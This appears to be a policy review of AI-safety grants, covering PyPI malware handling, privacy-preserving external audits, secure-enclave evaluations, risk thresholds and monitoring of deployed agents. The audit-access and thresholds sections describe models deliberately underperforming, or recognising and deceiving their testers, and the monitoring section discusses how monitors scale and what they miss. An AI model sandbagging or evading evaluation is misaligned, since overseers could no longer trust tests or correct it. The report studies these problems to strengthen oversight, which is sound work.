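The fourth grant paid for better infrastructure rather than research on AI models. Most machine learning software uses the programming language Python, and developers download much of it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a free public library run by the Python Software Foundation. Anyone can upload a package, so an attacker can publish malicious code under a name similar to a popular package's and steal passwords from people who install it by mistake. At an AI company, those might include the credentials that protect its models.

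Mohanan (2023), in *Announcing the launch of PyPI Malware Reporting and Response project*, said that CSET was funding a year of work on how PyPI handles malware reports. PyPI then had more than 450,000 packages and took reports by email. Each report went to four administrators, any of whom could inspect the package, remove it and reply, so two of them could answer the same message or all four could miss it.

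The project began by measuring how many malware reports PyPI received. PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) counted 1,303 email threads between early March and mid-August, or about eight a day, including some duplicates and spam. Most received a response within about eight hours. PyPI had removed more than 12,000 projects in 2022, up from about 500 in 2020.

In September 2023 the administrators moved to a shared inbox where they could assign reports and close them. The share of reports that got a reply within an hour rose from 68% to 80%, and the share that waited more than 12 hours fell from 10% to zero. But the share that got a reply within 15 minutes fell from 53% to 40%. There were only 59 reports before the change and 31 after it, so these differences could easily be chance.

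PyPI made a larger change in March 2024, when it added a button for reporting malware to each project's page (*Malware Reporting Evolved*, 2024). Logged-in users give a reason and a link to the suspicious code, so administrators no longer have to piece the case together from an email. PyPI also began testing a way for security researchers' software to file reports directly. Mohanan had listed this among the project's aims, although the announcement does not mention CSET.

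Gooding (2024) reports in *PyPI Slashes Malware Response Time* that by August 2024, PyPI was resolving 90% of issues in under 24 hours and had removed 900 projects since March. The title is hard to reconcile with PyPI's own baseline, since administrators had already answered 90% of reports within 12 hours in the last weeks of the old system. The two figures may measure different things, since a first reply doesn't always resolve a report. PyPI had also gained a safety and security engineer, whom AWS, Amazon's cloud business, expected to speed up malware removal. The public figures therefore can't show how much difference FRG's money made.

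For a policymaker, the more useful finding may be how few people were guarding software that a whole industry depends on. Faster handling of reports also can't prevent the damage a malicious package can do before someone notices and reports it. OpenSSF, an open-source security group, suggests that developers who use JavaScript's equivalent library wait seven days before installing a new release, because researchers identify most malicious packages within three days.

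PyPI is now trying to catch problems before anyone reports them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million* describes a two-year commitment by Anthropic that will help pay for tools to review every package automatically as it is uploaded.

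## What has it funded on outside scrutiny, release decisions and risk limits for frontier models?

The other five grants on CSET's list fund research on how outsiders can check AI systems, when to release those systems, and how to monitor them after release. The grant to OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for studying private data, is the best documented.

### Studying recommendation algorithms from outside

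A listed FRG grant supported OpenMined's work on the Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, which built tools for independent research on what platforms recommend to their users. The Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups that works against terrorist content online, launched the initiative in 2022. New Zealand and France founded the coalition after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 and streamed the attack on Facebook.

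Platforms hesitate to share such data because it contains personal information and trade secrets. OpenMined's free software, PySyft, lets a researcher analyze the data without seeing it. The platform loads the real data onto its own server and gives the researcher invented data with the same structure. The researcher writes an analysis program using the invented data, then sends the program to the platform with an explanation. If the platform approves, the server runs the program on the real data and returns only the results.

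Even a summary can reveal something about an individual, so the project also used differential privacy, which adds random noise to each result. The amount of noise depends on a number, ε. Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 1.1 when ε is 0.1. The company sets a total privacy budget, and each question uses part of it.

Four researchers used the system to query LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion, according to a UK government case study, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*. They found that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos (Beers and Toner, 2025, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*). Dailymotion's recommendations were much more concentrated than LinkedIn's, with the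 top 10% of Dailymotion videos receiving 75% of them (OpenMined, *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*).

The project showed that outsiders can get useful answers from data they never see. Violent extremism was the reason for the project, but none of the findings that OpenMined highlights is about it. The companies also chose what data to load and could refuse any question. Beers and Toner's list of features for future versions includes protection against a company deleting records or substituting a different model.

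### Testing a private model with private questions

Testing a language model is harder because the evaluator has secrets too. If a developer sees the test questions, the questions may end up in the model's training data, and a high score then means little. Questions about weapons may also be too sensitive for a government to share. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly.

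OpenMined's solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages that nobody else can forge. The enclave encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the cloud company running the machine cannot read it. A test then works as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator exchange mock versions of the model and the questions, and use them to write the test program.
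2. Each side reviews the program and approves it.
3. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of its software, which would change if anyone altered the software. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches what it approved.
4. The developer sends in the real model and the evaluator sends in the real questions, both encrypted.
5. The enclave runs the program, releases the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them, and shuts down.

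In 2024 OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). CSET described the exercise as the first of its kind. Neither side risked any real secrets, because Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model from OpenAI, instead of its own model, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*).

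The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the program. The exercise showed that a company and a government can agree on a test and enforce the agreement through software. It did not show that the method could hide a model's design, which the evaluator could see in full, or that it would work for models that need many chips, where the timing of messages between chips might leak information.

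Beers and Toner nevertheless concluded that the basic research problems had been solved and that companies could no longer treat privacy, security or intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse access. A test with public materials could not support so strong a conclusion. Toner also directs the program that funded OpenMined, so the article is not an independent assessment. OpenMined now says that the 2024 exercise missed the central milestone of protecting two organizations' real secrets.

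In 2026, Google DeepMind let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary model, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The nonprofit AVERI used unpublished questions on hazards such as cyberattacks and self-harm, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions about harmful content. The tests were double-blind, meaning that Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

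*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that some gaps remain. A developer can keep parts of its code hidden if the enclave confirms that those parts use only approved functions, which cannot send data out. Google's code, however, relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so outsiders could not check all of it, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted.

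An enclave is also secure only if the cloud provider and the chipmaker do not collude against the user. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the enclave's fingerprint, so the evaluators still had to place considerable trust in the company they were testing. The test used a single graphics chip, and the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues do not report how safe the model turned out to be.

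FRG probably deserves only a little of the credit for this work. CSET calls OpenMined "FRG-funded" but does not say that FRG paid for the 2024 exercise. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, published by OpenMined, acknowledges early funding from CSET and the multi-year support from Coefficient Giving that carried the work from early prototypes to the Google test. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving gave $10.9 million over two years for secure enclaves, according to Good Ventures, and another $6 million in *OpenMined Software for AI Audits*. The size of FRG's grant is not public, but even $750,000, the maximum in its first two calls, would be less than 5% of that combined $16.9 million.

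Better technology also cannot make an unwilling company take part. In OpenMined's projects up to early 2025, the owner could veto any question. Beers and Toner therefore want legal protection for outside researchers and laws that require companies to accept some projects. They cite as an example a proposed US law that would make social media companies give data to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

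### How much access an auditor needs

FRG funded Percy Liang and Daniel Ho of Stanford University to study what type of access to a model a meaningful audit needs. A law that gives auditors "access" could mean anything from a chatbot account to on-site work at the company. CSET's list gives the question but no results. The main options are clear from other work, including *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by FRG's UC Berkeley grantees Raman, Madkour and colleagues.

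| Access | What an auditor can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Queries through the company's interface | See how the model answers and whether its answers are consistent | The company can see the questions and limit the kinds of test |
| Approved analysis of usage records | Study how the system behaves with real users | The company supplies the records |
| Queries inside a secure enclave | Ask questions that the company cannot see | Both sides have to approve the program |
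| A version without safeguards, or permission to retrain the model | Estimate what a determined user could get from it | The company has to prepare or allow it |
| The model's weights | Examine its internal activity and repeat tests exactly | The company risks theft, and the auditor may need a lot of computing power |
| Full internal access | Test the model during training and read internal risk records | The auditor works under the company's rules |

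The right level of access depends on what the auditor is checking. If a company claims that its model always refuses a certain kind of request, one such request that gets an answer disproves the claim. Queries are much weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the model may perform badly on purpose or the auditor may not have found the right prompt. Retraining the model or examining its internal activity can help with that problem.

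Deeper access is useful only if auditors have methods that work. Some researchers try to detect lies by checking whether a model's answer matches what its internal activity represents as true. Raman and colleagues judged in 2025 that such methods were not ready for high-stakes use. In the meantime, a law could require companies to let auditors retrain models to test for dangerous abilities, without requiring companies to hand over their weights.

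### Release strategies

FRG also funded Peter Henderson of Princeton University to study the safety of different ways to release a model. CSET's list gives no results for this grant or the Stanford one. FRG probably chose both at the end of 2024, because CSET said the projects chosen then would help developers decide how to release frontier models.

Raman and colleagues concluded in early 2025 that almost all safeguards were unreliable, because users could get around them or undo them by retraining the model. This matters most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights.

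They advise judging an open-weight model by what it could do without its safeguards and leaving a wide safety margin. For example, a developer might set the limit halfway to the abilities of a human expert. They also object to approving a new open model on the grounds that it is only slightly riskier than the previous one. If each release adds 10% to the risk, ten releases multiply it by about 2.6.

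### Setting a limit on intolerable risk

In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable. FRG's Berkeley grant went to Jessica Newman, Deepika Raman and Anthony Barrett for work on setting such thresholds. The 2025 paper acknowledges FRG's support for the team's continuing work. Barrett co-wrote a November 2024 draft of the paper but is not an author of the 2025 version.

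Raman and colleagues propose thresholds in eight areas, including cyberattacks, deception and discrimination. For deception, they consider a model intolerable if it can substantially and persistently deceive the people testing it. Because that is hard to measure directly, they suggest measuring whether the model can tell a test from real use. A model that cannot tell should be right about half the time. If it is right at least 60% of the time, they would have its developer stop making it more powerful unless there was strong evidence that its goals were safe.

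The number of test questions makes a large difference. Suppose a model gets 55% of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 65%, so the developer cannot rule out a true rate above the limit. With 1,000 questions and the same score, the interval narrows to about 52% to 58%, entirely below the limit. Raman and colleagues recommend collecting more data whenever the interval includes the limit.

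The paper acknowledges a more basic weakness in the test. A model could deceive its testers by answering at random and scoring 50%, however well it understood its situation. The paper expresses high confidence in the general rule against deceiving testers but much less in the 60% figure, and it advises regulators to rely mainly on the general rule.

Critics can fairly object that such numbers have little evidence behind them. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, also found it unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. One version of the Berkeley team's limit for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is an increase of 25 percentage points in an attacker's chance of success. This roughly matches a warning level that Anthropic had used, but Raman and colleagues do not derive it from an estimate of the likely harm.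 A model that raised the chance from 1% to 20% would stay under the limit, even though it made success 20 times as likely.

They reply that society should aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds, because good evidence about rare disasters is scarce and waiting for it could mean waiting until a disaster happens. They would therefore set limits low and revise them as evidence improves, and not every limit would require a developer to stop. This argument for cautious limits is convincing, but it does not explain why 60% is better than 55% or 70%. If limits are too low, repeated false alarms may also lead developers and regulators to stop taking them seriously.

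*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reported that by June 2025 models were approaching the thresholds that companies had set for themselves. A year later, the companies had still not settled on common limits. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that published thresholds differed so much that outsiders had trouble comparing them or checking whether a model had crossed one. The Berkeley proposals have had some influence on research, at least. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) links to them but offers measurable warning signs instead of a single limit.

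### Monitoring AI agents

Tests before release cannot catch every failure, and an agent's mistakes can do harm before anyone notices. FRG funded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, to develop a framework for monitoring agents after deployment. The nonprofit's *Agents of Change* credits CSET with seed funding for this work. The first publication, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, came out in September 2025, and its authors include staff from OpenAI, Microsoft and CSET.

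Real-time failure detection uses software to watch an agent as it works, and to stop it or alert a person when something looks wrong. The report recommends closer monitoring as the stakes rise, as actions become harder to undo, and as the agent gains more "affordances", meaning the tools, memory and planning abilities that determine what it can do.

| Factor | Lighter monitoring | Closer monitoring |
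|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Summarizing text or scheduling | Handling financial data or affecting someone's health |
| Reversibility | Working in a test environment | Transferring money, deleting data or sending messages |
| Affordances | Fixed tools and limited memory | Choosing its own tools and remembering past sessions |

An agent that pays invoices needs close monitoring on the first two counts, even if it uses only one fixed tool. Checks should happen before the agent acts, while it acts, and across a series of steps that each look harmless. Many cases are less clear. A scheduling agent, for example, has low stakes but may send emails that nobody can take back. The tables are illustrations rather than a scoring system, so a company still has to decide how to weigh the factors.

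Monitoring an AI agent can take about as much computing as running it. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes how Anthropic cut the extra computing needed for one safety filter from 23% to about 1%. It ran a light check on everything and a heavier one only on suspicious cases. For example, if the light check adds 0.5% and sends 2% of traffic to a check that adds 23%, the total is just under 1%. But anything the light check misses never reaches the heavier one.

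People also have to review the alerts, and there may be far too many, as with the transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag. Some critics would rather limit what agents can do. Srikumar, who leads the Partnership on AI's safety program, and Nguyen agree that limits are useful but argue that they prevent only failures someone has predicted.

Companies are still far from being able to follow this advice. Srikumar and Nguyen wrote in July 2026 that no mature system existed for monitoring agents at the scale at which they were being used. *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, a later report from the Partnership on AI, found that the software used to build agents does not consistently keep the records needed for monitoring. Regulators who require human oversight of agents may therefore need to require those records too.

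### Compute governance

The "hardware-based features" that CSET lists among FRG's interests could also help with compute governance, which means overseeing AI through the chips needed to train and run it. For instance, a regulator might want to use such features to verify what software a chip had run or how large a training run was.

None of the nine listed grants is devoted to compute governance. OpenMined's work comes closest because it uses secure enclaves, which rely on secrets built into a chip to prove what software they have loaded. But OpenMined uses that proof to protect a test both sides have agreed to, whereas a regulator would need proof about computing that a company might prefer to hide. FRG may have funded compute governance through a grant not on its list.
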